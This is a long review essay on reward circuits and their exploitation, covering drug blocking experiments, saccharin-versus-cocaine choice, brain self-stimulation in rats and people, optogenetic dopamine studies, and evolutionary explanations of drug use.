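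Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested the same assumption in another way. As Redish describes the experiment, rats learned to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, the remaining lever should keep gaining value because even a smaller dose adds some dopamine. If the rats had learned to expect the original dose, the lever should lose value. The results did not fit the model.

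These findings count against the "max" in the formula, but not against the claim that cocaine adds dopamine, which researchers have measured directly. If we drop the "max" and keep D, the drug's value settles at 1.2 and the error falls to zero, so blocking occurs. Cutting the dose then produces a negative error. On this version of the theory, a rat learns from cocaine much as it would from an unusually good meal, even though the dopamine comes from blocked reuptake rather than from food.

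Redish answers that most rats in these experiments are not addicted. When a drug becomes hard enough to get, most animals stop taking it. A small proportion keep taking it, similar to the share of human users who become addicted. The model may describe only this minority.

Jaffe and colleagues looked for such a group using nicotine, which they thought more likely than cocaine to disrupt blocking because of its effect on dopamine bursts. They gave 134 male rats either food or infusions of nicotine. For ten days, some rats got the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone, while control rats got the cue and the reward at separate times. For the next four days, every rat got a second cue with the reward. The rats could then press two levers, one of which turned on the second cue. A rat that had learned to value this cue should make more than half of its presses on that lever.

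Blocking occurred with food. Rats that already had a cue for the food made 59 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue, compared with 69 per cent for the controls. With nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, so there was no sign of blocking. But neither nicotine figure was reliably above 50 per cent, so there was little sign that either group had learned about the second cue, and blocking can't be detected if the controls learned nothing.

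The better evidence comes from seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. They made 91 per cent of their presses on the lever for that cue and 74 per cent on the lever for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. In eight comparable rats that got food, the share fell from 92 to 66 per cent, which was significant. Redish wrote in 2021 that the high responders on nicotine behaved exactly as the model predicted. This seems too generous to me, because with only seven rats a real drop of 17 points could easily fail to reach significance. It is still plausible that blocking fails in a vulnerable minority, but testing this would take a larger experiment.

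Another of the model's predictions has done better. In a trained animal, dopamine should surge at the cue, as it does with food, and again when the drug arrives, since the drug's chemical effect doesn't depend on surprise. Redish could already cite a 2003 experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both surges in rats trained with cocaine. In 2009, Aragona and colleagues found that the cue surge happens in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug surge in its outer shell. A model with a single error signal can't represent this separation. The separation might also help explain the blocking results, if rats don't learn about new cues from dopamine in the shell, but that is a guess.

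### Do food and drugs activate the same neurons?

Researchers often say that drugs "hijack" circuits that evolved for natural rewards. Most of the evidence used to come from comparing animals given drugs with other animals given food. In *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024) instead followed neurons in the same mice as the animals ate, drank and received a drug.

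The researchers used a protein that glows when a neuron is active and watched the core of the nucleus accumbens through an implanted lens. With its head held still, each hungry or thirsty mouse licked liquid food or water from a spout. It then got daily injections of just one drug, either cocaine or morphine, for five days. The researchers recorded again as the mouse ate and drank during withdrawal.

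The neurons they watched receive dopamine rather than release it. The two main types, D1 and D2, carry different dopamine receptors. In a separate test, mice preferred the side of a box where a laser switched on their D1 neurons and avoided the side where it switched on their D2 neurons.

Among D1 neurons, the overlap was nearly complete. Of the 111 that responded to food, water or cocaine, only 5 responded to cocaine alone, and in mice given morphine, only 5 of 85 responded to morphine alone. Neurons that responded to both a drug and a natural reward tended to respond more strongly to the drug.

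The hijacking account fits the D2 neurons less well. Morphine activated 75 D2 neurons that also responded to food or water, but also 41 that did not. Cocaine activated only a few D2 neurons, with no significant overlap with those that responded to food or water, and their responses to cocaine were no stronger than their responses to food and water.

The neuron counts are large, but they come from only three mice for each combination of drug and neuron type. The comparison of strength is also imperfect, because the researchers measured responses to food and water as the mice consumed them, but responses to cocaine 20 to 40 minutes after an injection. Drugs also make mice run, and some neurons in this region respond to movement. Running is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Tan and colleagues found that cocaine had a greater effect on the coordination of D1 neurons that did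 not follow the animal's movements.

The responses also changed with repeated doses. One group of D1 neurons responded more strongly to cocaine over the five days, an increase the researchers had not seen when mice repeatedly ate or drank. During cocaine withdrawal, fewer D1 neurons responded to a meal. Separate groups of these neurons are normally active when a mouse starts, continues and stops eating, but this pattern broke down during withdrawal. Morphine withdrawal changed D1 neurons little but made D2 neurons respond more.

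Mice that got either drug for five days ate less, drank less and lost weight compared with mice that got salt water. This did not happen when the researchers silenced neurons in the nucleus accumbens, or when they disabled a gene there called *Rheb*. So the drugs reduced eating and drinking through this region. Switching on D1 or D2 neurons with a laser also made hungry mice eat less, so the drugs may suppress eating just by keeping these neurons active, without making the mice value food less.

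The experiment gives good evidence that drugs and food affect many of the same neurons, but less evidence about how they do so. Food affects these neurons through the tongue, the gut and the evaluator, while cocaine can affect them even when the mouth and stomach are empty. The researchers also injected the drugs without giving the mice a choice, so the recordings can't show which reward a mouse would choose.

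### Sweet water or cocaine

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between cocaine and sweetened water in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, the much-quoted study from the dispute over food addiction. One lever sent 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and another gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, a rat first tried each lever twice to learn what it did. It then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, and got only the reward it chose.

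About 94 per cent of the rats preferred saccharin to cocaine. In the main group of 43, the preference was clear by the second day, and on average rats chose cocaine about 16 per cent of the time. They still found cocaine rewarding, since they came to prefer its lever when the saccharin lever did nothing, and they also preferred cocaine to plain water.

Lenoir and colleagues tried several ways to shift the preference from saccharin to cocaine. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, about three times as long as cocaine takes to act. They also raised the number of presses required for either reward from two to eight. The delay slightly weakened the preference for saccharin and the extra presses strengthened it, but none of these changes reversed it.

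A history of heavy use did not make rats prefer cocaine to saccharin either. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day for about three weeks, and their daily intake rose from 7 to 26 milligrams, an escalation that researchers treat as a hallmark of addiction. After ten days of choosing between the cocaine and saccharin levers, none of them preferred cocaine. Ten other rats could take as much cocaine as they liked for an hour before making their choices, and they also switched to saccharin.

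Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so the rats that chose it over cocaine were responding to a false cue for sugar. Lenoir and colleagues describe highly sweetened drinks as supernormal stimuli. The lack of calories made little difference to the choice, since rats also preferred equally sweet sugar water to cocaine.

The result is hard to explain if more dopamine always means more reward. Lenoir and colleagues pooled data from 18 papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more than sucrose or saccharin does. They suggest that the receiving neurons may adapt to the high dopamine levels, so that the extra dopamine has less effect than expected. Another possibility is that sweetness acts strongly on the brain's opioid system, which could influence choice more than dopamine does.

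Cocaine also activates stress circuits, so rats may have mixed feelings about it. When only one lever was available, rats took an average of 49 seconds to press for cocaine and 6 seconds to press for saccharin. But the rats with three weeks of heavy use no longer took significantly longer to press for cocaine than for saccharin, and they still preferred saccharin.

Monkeys have given different results. In several experiments, most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over food, sometimes even as they lost a dangerous amount of weight. Lenoir and colleagues object that the food in most of these studies was barely sweet or required ten times as many presses as the drug. But in one study, both required the same number of presses, and all the monkeys preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet. Sweet drinks may be more rewarding than dry sugar, one pellet may have been too little,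 or primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats.

Even in rats, how much cocaine appears to be valued depends on the test. In another common test, the number of lever presses required for each reward keeps doubling until the animal gives up. Redish notes that rats press more for cocaine than for saccharin in this test. He suggests that the two tests draw on different decision systems, which may value cocaine differently. Repeated pressing would depend mainly on habit, while a choice between two levers would make the rat compare outcomes.

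The timing of the choices may also have led the choice test to underestimate how much rats value staying intoxicated. Rats with free access to cocaine wait about 4 minutes after a dose of 0.25 milligrams before taking another, and about 17 minutes after a dose six times as large. This is roughly what one would expect if they were trying to keep the drug in their bodies at a steady level, as some models of drug-taking propose. Rats in the choice test could not do this, because the effects of one dose had worn off before the next choice. However, the rats that took cocaine freely for an hour beforehand chose saccharin while the drug was still in their systems, which is evidence against this explanation.

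A few rats do choose cocaine. According to Redish, a later study found that these rats also tend to overvalue the drug in other ways, such as crossing an electrified floor to get it. Cocaine may be as overwhelming for them as its reputation suggests, but for most rats it is one strong reward among others.

Drugs therefore differ from food most clearly in mechanism. They can change dopamine without giving the senses or the gut anything to detect, and each drug does so in its own way. Cocaine also raises dopamine more than sweet drinks do, but rats that can have only one of the two do not reliably choose cocaine. Preference is thus a poor test of tampering, because if we ranked rewards by what rats choose, saccharin, which works through the tongue, would be a worse case than a drug that acts directly on dopamine.

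## What happens when an electrode supplies the signal?

An electrode in the right part of the brain can reward an animal directly, without food, drink or a drug. In intracranial self-stimulation, the animal presses a lever, a brief current fires the neurons near the electrode's tip, and the animal presses again. Experimenters can now use light to stimulate neurons more selectively.

### A misplaced electrode

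In the early 1950s at McGill University, James Olds and Peter Milner found by accident that a rat would return to the place where its brain had been stimulated. They meant to stimulate the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain involved in sleep. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, explains that Olds was new to the surgery and put his first electrode much too far forward. He then let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current from time to time. When he switched it on in a particular corner, the rat kept going back there, and when he changed the spot, the rat's preference changed too. The rat died before they finished testing it, and they could not recover its brain to see exactly where the electrode had been.

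Other researchers had stimulated the same regions before Olds. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs reported that electrical current made cats purr at 3 of more than 400 sites. All three were in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found that rats stimulated themselves fastest. Norgren thinks the earlier researchers missed the reward effect because they were physiologists studying other things, whereas Olds had trained as a psychologist and could recognize learning.

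Milner built a box with a lever so that rats could deliver the current themselves. In a 1956 article reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds described a rat that pressed about once every five seconds and went to sleep after he turned the current off.

The 1954 paper reports on 15 rats with electrodes in different places. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the lever worked for three hours and was then dead for 30 minutes. Olds and Milner divided the time into half-minutes and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results by site, including these:

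| Electrode site | Rats | Half-minutes with a response, current on | Half-minutes with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies in the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. At some other sites the current made no difference, and the two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate avoided the lever while it was live.

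Olds and Milner concluded that stimulating certain places deep in the brain is rewarding in itself. They called its control over rats with electrodes in the septal area "extreme" and thought it might exceed that of any reward previously used in animal experiments. But they tested only four such rats and did not compare the stimulation with food.

### How hard rats will work for it

Olds compared the current with food in later experiments, which he reviewed in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958). By then he had a much better map of where rats would seek stimulation. Of 76 electrodes placed roughly at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and the rest did neither. Rats pressed a lever about 200 times an hour for current to the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times for the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times for one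 part of the midbrain.

A rat pressing a pedal in a small box might be seeking the current or acting out of some kind of compulsion. To test this, Olds put hungry rats in a maze with either food or a live pedal at the end. By the end of the test, the rats running for current were as fast as those running for food. The first run for current each day is the most informative, because the rats had felt none since the day before. That run took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on later days. The rats had evidently learned where to go and did not need to feel the current again before running for it.

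In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at a second lever. Well-fed rats crossed the grid for stimulation even when the shocks were much more painful than those that rats tolerated for food after a day without eating.

Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus also showed no sign of having had enough. One pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. But this varied by site. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in total, whether it had the lever for one hour or 24.

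More current was not always better, either. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered identical pulses, but one also raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range instead of raising it as high as it would go. One possible reason is that a stronger current reaches more neurons. Olds found that in the middle hypothalamus, where rewarding and punishing areas lie close together, raising the current could temporarily slow the pressing.

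### Did rats press until they starved?

Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment does not support the common claim that some rats in these experiments pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Its sessions lasted three hours, and the rats could eat and drink normally outside the box. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, is one source that makes the claim.

In an experiment published in 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to get food by pressing a lever. During that hour, a second lever delivered brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing the stimulation lever that they lost weight to the point of starvation.

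The one-hour limit is essential. Suppose a rat needs 40 minutes to earn and eat a day's food. With both levers available all day, it can stimulate itself for many hours and still eat enough. But if both are available only during the same hour, more than 20 minutes of stimulation leaves it short of food, and it can't make up the loss later. In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had already given rats food, water and stimulation around the clock. The rats stimulated themselves for weeks and still ate enough to keep up their weight.

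Routtenberg and Lindy's result is still remarkable because hunger should make food more attractive each day, yet for these rats it never became attractive enough to outweigh the stimulation. The result shows that rats can choose strong stimulation over food when they have limited time for both, but not that a rat with a lever in its cage will neglect to eat. A rat that always takes the larger immediate reward would starve under this schedule, even if it would eat enough to live to old age with food always available.

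### One scale for sugar and current

Kent Conover and Peter Shizgal measured this kind of competition more precisely in 1994. Their rats chose between trains of electrical pulses to the lateral hypothalamus and small amounts of sugar water delivered straight into the mouth. When the pulses were weak, the rats took the sugar. As the experimenters strengthened the pulses, the rats switched to the stimulation and eventually gave up the sugar altogether. The strength at which a rat had no preference gives the value of the sugar in units of stimulation.

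Conover and Shizgal also found that rats preferred sugar plus stimulation to the same stimulation alone, as if the sugar had made the pulses stronger.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose the stimulation is worth 5 to a rat and the sugar is worth 3. If the rat responds only to the better of two rewards that arrive together, the pair is worth 5, and the rat should not care whether it gets the sugar as well. If the values add, the pair is worth 8, and the rat should trade it only for stronger stimulation. The rats behaved more like the second case. (Their choices do not require the values to add exactly, only that the sugar still counts when the stimulation is worth more.)

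This suggests that the brain values sugar and stimulation on one scale. The current seems to imitate a signal that comes after taste and carries how good something is, but not what it is. Conover, Shizgal and Barbara Woodside found evidence against the simpler explanation that the current just makes the drink taste sweeter. Stimulation also combines with salt water, which rats value most when they are short of salt, and the current is unlikely to taste like both sugar and salt.

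In a companion experiment, the sugar lost value to the rats as it accumulated in the gut, but the stimulation kept its value. The electrode puts nothing in the gut, which may be why hypothalamic stimulation can go on for so long.

The state of the body can still affect self-stimulation. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that depriving rats of food often greatly increased self-stimulation at sites where stimulation also made them eat. Every rat that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current produces what Robinson and Berridge call "wanting", rather than satisfaction, it is less odd that it both acts as a reward and makes rats eat.

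Conover and Shizgal's rats reliably switched from sugar to stimulation when the stimulation was made stronger, whereas most of Lenoir and colleagues' rats still preferred saccharin to cocaine at larger doses. The experiments differ in many ways, including how quickly each reward arrives, so they can't be used to rank drugs against electrodes. But they suggest that it matters where and how strongly an intervention acts on the brain.

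### Using light to stand in for a prediction error

An electrode stimulates whatever neurons are near its tip. Olds estimated that his reached cells at least half a millimetre away, a range that includes many kinds of neuron in a rat's brain. The 2025 review *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* recounts later findings that drugs and lesions that block dopamine disrupt self-stimulation. But these methods are also imprecise, and the drugs act over long periods. Optogenetics is much better for testing what a brief burst of dopamine does.

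Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used it in the blocking experiment mentioned earlier. Rats first spent about two weeks learning that a sound meant they could get sugar water by putting their heads into a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp came on with the sound. Normally, the sound would have blocked learning about the lamp.

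In one group of rats, a laser activated the dopamine neurons for a second each time sugar arrived. A second group got the same laser light but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to it. A third group had responsive neurons, but the laser came on between trials. The next day, the lamp came on alone. On the first trial, rats in the first group spent more time in the port than rats in either of the other groups. But the difference faded over the next two trials, and the average over all three narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

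Here the laser stood in for a positive prediction error, but Steinberg and colleagues also tried using it to cancel a negative one. They taught rats that a sound meant sugar and then replaced the sugar with water. Most rats soon lost interest, but those whose dopamine neurons were activated by the laser as the water arrived kept coming to the port. The same happened in a later test with no liquid. Some of the effect lasted until the next day, when the laser was off. The stimulated rats still responded less than they had for sugar, so the laser did not fully make up for the missing reward.

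The laser does not seem to have made the sugar more enjoyable or valuable. Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two flavours of sugar water that they liked equally, and fired the laser while the rats drank one of them. When the rats later had both flavours in their home cages, without the laser, they still showed no preference.

Conover and Shizgal found that stimulation adds to the value of sugar, but their rats got the stimulation as part of the option they were choosing, whereas Steinberg's rats chose between flavours after the stimulation had stopped. Both results can be right if stimulation adds value when it comes with the sugar but leaves little of that value attached to the taste. Steinberg's rats would also poke their noses into a hole for the laser alone, so the stimulation itself was rewarding.

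Later experiments have made it less clear that the laser supplies a standard prediction error. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as rats learned that a cue was followed by another event. An ordinary prediction error should have given the cue value, but in all three experiments the cue gained none, and the rats learned only what it predicted. Pan found that stimulation at the time of reward could make animals seek the reward, but stimulation in place of a cue could not. Shizgal, in the abstract of a 2018 talk at McGill University, also reported self-stimulation results that he found hard to reconcile with the prediction-error theory.

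### Mice that accept a shock

In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues tested whether dopamine alone could produce the behaviour seen in addiction. Mice pressed a lever to fire a laser into the ventral tegmental area, where it activated only dopamine neurons. The laser imitated the bursts that natural rewards produce, but each press delivered 30 of them, after a five-second delay meant to resemble that of an injected drug.

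The mice could stimulate themselves up to 80 times in a daily two-hour session, and they were soon using all 80 within the first hour. A month after the last of 12 sessions, they still pressed the lever energetically when it produced only the cue that had accompanied the laser. An injection of cocaine before a session made them press less, which suggests that the drug and the laser act on some of the same circuits, though a large dose of cocaine also disrupts a mouse's behaviour in other ways.

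The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a mild shock to the feet. They ran the same test on other mice that were pressing for cocaine or sugar water. They counted a mouse as persisting if its intake fell by less than 20 per cent and as stopping if its intake fell by more than 80 per cent.

| Reward | Mice | Persisted | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
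| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine neurons directly may be much more addictive than any drug. The laser acts faster than any drug can, which could explain part of the large gap between it and cocaine. The comparison with sugar is less fair because the researchers had set the shock at a level that would stop mice pressing for sugar, and these mice had as much food as they wanted. Hungry mice might have put up with more. None of the mice had another reward to choose, so the experiment can't show how many would have given up the laser for something sweet, as most of Lenoir and colleagues' rats gave up cocaine.

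Even with the laser as the reward, about a third of the mice stopped pressing once the shocks began. Before then, these mice had pressed as much as the others and had been willing to work about as hard, and they were no less sensitive to pain. Impatience best predicted which mice would persist. By the end of training, those mice made more useless presses in the five seconds before the laser came on. They had not done so at the start, so the difference seems to have developed with experience.

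The orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, was also more active in the mice that persisted. When the researchers used a drug to reduce its activity in another 16 mice, only 5 persisted, compared with 14 of the same mice without the drug. The mice were always tested with the drug first, so extra practice with the laser may explain some of the rise, but 5 out of 16 (31 per cent) is also well below the 68 per cent that persisted in the original group.

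A follow-up found a similar split, with about 60 per cent of mice persisting and 40 per cent giving up, according to Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018). Connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a region involved in voluntary action, had strengthened only in the mice that persisted. Weakening these connections made persistent mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening them made the others more willing. Each change lasted six days. The mice were genetically identical, according to Swissinfo's *Brain circuit driving addictive behaviour identified*, so inherited differences probably don't explain the split.

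Direct control of the reward signal therefore does not automatically produce compulsion. The laser got all the mice to press, but whether a mouse kept pressing despite punishment depended on changes elsewhere in its brain.

### Self-stimulation in people

The human evidence comes from a few seriously ill patients, and an ethics committee today would not approve much of the research. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons. One had narcolepsy, and stimulating his septal area helped keep him awake. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and he sometimes pressed the button frantically.

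The other man had epilepsy. The button he pressed most often stimulated part of his thalamus, and he did not find it pleasant. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it. Anyone who had only counted his presses, as experimenters do with rats, would have concluded that he enjoyed this button most.

Heath's best-known patient is a young man called B-19, whom he and Charles Moan stimulated in the early 1970s as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation. B-19 pressed a button to stimulate himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and protested when they took it away. Heath described him as euphoric. Berridge doubts this, because the published reports do not quote B-19 as clearly saying that the stimulation itself felt good. The reports describe sexual arousal and a strong urge to keep pressing. Both could occur without much pleasure, and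 it is no longer possible to ask him.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a case more carefully in 1986. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. It did little for the pain, but she found that it could produce erotic sensations. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to try to increase the current. The stimulation gave her some pleasure, or something close to it, but also anxiety and episodes of a racing heart.

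At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, and soon afterwards she would demand it back. She knew exactly where the reward signal came from but could not stop adjusting the dial, whereas De Font-Reaulx's comparison with an optical illusion suggests that people can discount such a signal once they know it is artificial.

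## Why did evolution leave reward circuits open to exploitation?

The usual explanation is that natural selection has not had time to protect reward circuits from drugs. Pure drugs and the fastest ways of getting them to the brain are recent. This would be an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait evolved under conditions different from the current ones. But some anthropologists argue that our ancestors ate plants containing drugs for millions of years. If they are right, lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

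### New drugs and old circuits

Nesse and Berridge (1997) set out the mismatch explanation in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*. They argue that a drug that makes people feel good gives a false signal of a benefit to survival or reproduction. The drug acts directly on evolutionarily old brain mechanisms and bypasses the processing that normally comes first. People can then keep taking it after it stops giving them pleasure.

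Nesse accepts that drugs themselves are old, but in *Why Drugs Please Humans* (Media Awareness Project, 1998) he says their purity, availability and delivery are new. He compares them to a virus against which we have not yet evolved defences. *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’* (Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan, 2013) quotes the addiction researcher Roy Wise, who lists the inventions he thinks made addiction possible: controlled fire for smoking, the syringe for injecting, and the cork and bottle for storing alcohol.

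The syringe dates from the 1850s, about seven human generations ago. Nesse and Berridge thought hundreds of generations of exposure would probably produce some resistance. Even then, selection could act only if the people most drawn to a drug left fewer children. Tobacco kills most of its victims after they have had their children, so resistance to it might evolve slowly no matter how many generations smoked.

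Electrodes are the extreme case. Before the twentieth century, no animal could use one to stimulate its own brain, so selection could not have favoured resistance to such stimulation. In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) reject the mismatch explanation for drugs but accept that Olds and Milner's stimulation has no natural parallel in the rat's evolutionary history.

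### Plants that poison nervous systems

Caffeine, nicotine, cocaine, morphine and THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, all come from plants. Sullivan and colleagues argue that plants evolved these chemicals to stop animals eating them. The best evidence comes from a wild North American tobacco, which more than 20 kinds of herbivore attack. Plants that researchers genetically altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to herbivores as unaltered plants. When no herbivores were about, treating this tobacco with a hormone that raises its defences cut its seed production by 26 per cent. The plants would therefore be unlikely to keep making these chemicals if they did nothing useful.

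Hagen, Sullivan and colleagues (2009), in *Ecology and neurobiology of toxin avoidance and the paradox of drug reward*, acknowledge that nicotine is the only popular plant drug with a conclusively proven role in plant defence. They expect the same to be shown for the others, since early studies of caffeine, cocaine and other drugs also suggest a defensive role.

If plants have been poisoning animals for some 400 million years, animals should have evolved ways to cope. Sullivan and colleagues looked for signs of this in the cytochrome P450 enzymes, a large family, concentrated in the liver, that breaks down foreign chemicals. Humans still have working enzymes that break down nicotine, cocaine, codeine and caffeine. Without selection to preserve these enzymes, random mutations should gradually have disabled them.

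A second line of evidence comes from comparing genetic changes that alter a protein with those that leave it the same. If altering the protein did no harm, the ratio of the first kind to the second, adjusted for the number of places where each could occur, should be about 1. A study of 11 of these genes in 93 people from several ethnic groups found a ratio of 0.27. For CYP2A6, the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, the ratio was 0.08. So selection has been removing most changes to these proteins.

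Another gene, CYP2D6, varies between populations. Its enzyme breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds. About 16 per cent of copies of the gene in Ethiopians have increased activity, compared with 1 to 5 per cent in Caucasians and at most 2 per cent in Asians. Many Ethiopians chew khat, a plant that contains amphetamine-like compounds, and Sullivan and colleagues suggest that local plants drove the difference. This is a guess based on geography, and CYP2D6 is an awkward example because its enzyme also makes codeine stronger by converting it into morphine.

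About 20 per cent of CYP2A6 gene copies in Japanese people produce no working enzyme, so roughly 4 per cent of Japanese people (0.2 × 0.2) inherit two such copies and lack the enzyme altogether. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the enzyme unimportant, because the same populations rarely lack CYP2D6, while Caucasians show roughly the reverse pattern, as one would expect if different plants had mattered in different places.

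These findings are good evidence that human ancestors regularly ate plant toxins. They are weaker evidence about drugs, because each enzyme handles many chemicals, and selection may have preserved it because it handles toxins that have no effect on reward. The findings also don't show how often a drug got past the liver and reached the brain in a large dose, and Nesse and Berridge's argument depends on that.

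Sullivan and colleagues also argue that people could get high doses of drugs before industrial production. Wild tobaccos generally contain more nicotine than commercial brands. Pre-industrial peoples also knew how to free a drug chemically from the plant and absorb it through the lining of the mouth, which avoids a first pass through the liver. Sullivan and colleagues infer from the simplicity of these methods that people may have used them for more than 100,000 years, but even that is recent compared with the age of the reward system.

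### The paradox of drug reward

People seek out nicotine and rats press levers for it, even though it is a toxin that plants evolved as a defence. Sullivan and colleagues call this the paradox of drug reward, because plants should not evolve defences that reward animals for eating them, and animals should not evolve brains that reward them for eating poison. The paradox applies to laboratory animals too, since rats also have a long history of exposure to plant toxins.

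Sullivan and colleagues also doubt that most drugs give a false signal of benefit. People trying tobacco for the first time usually feel sick, which accurately signals that they have taken a poison. Heroin may be a real mismatch, but few people use it. In a 2004 survey of Americans, 34 per cent had used tobacco in the past year, 11 per cent cannabis, 2.4 per cent cocaine and 0.2 per cent heroin. They conclude that the most euphoric drugs are a poor model for drug use in general.

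The nausea beginners feel fits better with the view that nicotine triggers a reward signal than with the view that people take up smoking because it feels good, since people can want something without liking it. A cigarette could make a beginner feel ill and still strengthen the behaviour that led to it.

The simplest explanation of the paradox is that the reward is an accident. A plant benefits from a toxin that does an animal more harm than good, or drives it away, even if some of the toxin's effects are pleasant. Nicotine evolved to act on receptors for acetylcholine, which muscles and many parts of the brain use, and some of those receptors happen to be on dopamine neurons. Nesse himself suggested in 2002 that a few toxins might activate reward circuits incidentally. Sullivan and colleagues respond that this doesn't explain why nausea and the aversion learned from it don't outweigh the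 reward.

Hagen and Tushingham (2019), in *The Prehistory of Psychoactive Drug Use*, describe the possibility that some plant toxins evolved to act on learning circuits because this made them better deterrents. A toxin that entered the brain and improved attention and memory would help an animal learn sooner to avoid the plant, much as a wasp's stripes help predators remember to leave the wasp alone. Nicotine and caffeine do seem to improve attention. If this idea is right, people have found another use for an effect that evolved to deter animals.

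### Did people evolve to take drugs?

Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan go further. In their neurotoxin regulation hypothesis, they propose that people evolved to consume plant toxins in controlled amounts, mainly because the toxins harm parasitic worms more than they harm us. They compare this to the appetite for salt, which people had long before anyone knew that the body needs sodium.

Some animals benefit from toxins in this way. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, grows less efficiently when its food contains nicotine. But nicotine also protects it from a wasp whose larvae eat it from the inside, so an infested caterpillar does better with nicotine than without it. Farmers have used nicotine, and arecoline from betel nut, to rid livestock of worms.

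Hagen and colleagues argue that people control their intake, because smokers adjust how they smoke to keep the nicotine in their blood fairly constant, and adults almost never die from smoking too much at once. If nicotine were purely rewarding, they argue, fatal overdoses should be common. But rats also space out their doses of cocaine to keep a roughly steady level, and they are unlikely to be doing so to fight worms. Ordinary discomfort from too much nicotine and craving from too little would produce the same pattern in smokers.

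A more serious difficulty is that tobacco is native to the Americas and reached people elsewhere only about 500 years ago. Hagen and colleagues concede that human exposure to nicotine is new in evolutionary terms. They suppose that selection favoured a taste for a whole class of plant toxins that includes nicotine. This could be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, and it means that even nicotine, its main example, is partly a case of mismatch.

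### Worms and tobacco among the Aka

The best field evidence comes from the Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin who have many intestinal worms and little access to deworming medicine. *Behavioral Ecology of Tobacco and Cannabis Use Among Aka Foragers* (Roulette, 2015) found that 95 per cent of the men smoked but few of the women did. Men whose saliva contained more cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, had fewer worms. Roulette's *High prevalence of cannabis use among Aka foragers of the Congo Basin* also reports fewer worms in men whose urine contained more of a cannabis breakdown product.

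Correlations like these could arise because smoking reduces worms, because sick men smoke less, or because a third factor affects both. An experiment can help separate these explanations. Hagen, Roulette and colleagues, in *Drugs are bad...for pathogens*, gave Aka men either a deworming drug or a placebo, without the men or the researchers knowing which. If people smoke to fight worms, the treated men should have smoked less afterwards.

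The drug worked against the worms. About two weeks later, the average egg score was 3.5 in the treated men and 13.7 in the placebo group. The effect on nicotine was much less clear. Cotinine rose by an average of 4 per cent in the treated men and 16 per cent in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The spread of the changes differed between the groups (p = 0.019), and the treatment's effect seemed to vary with a man's age and whether he used cannabis. But researchers who try several analyses will often find something significant by chance. Roulette states the result more strongly in the thesis, as a reduction in cotinine compared with the placebo.

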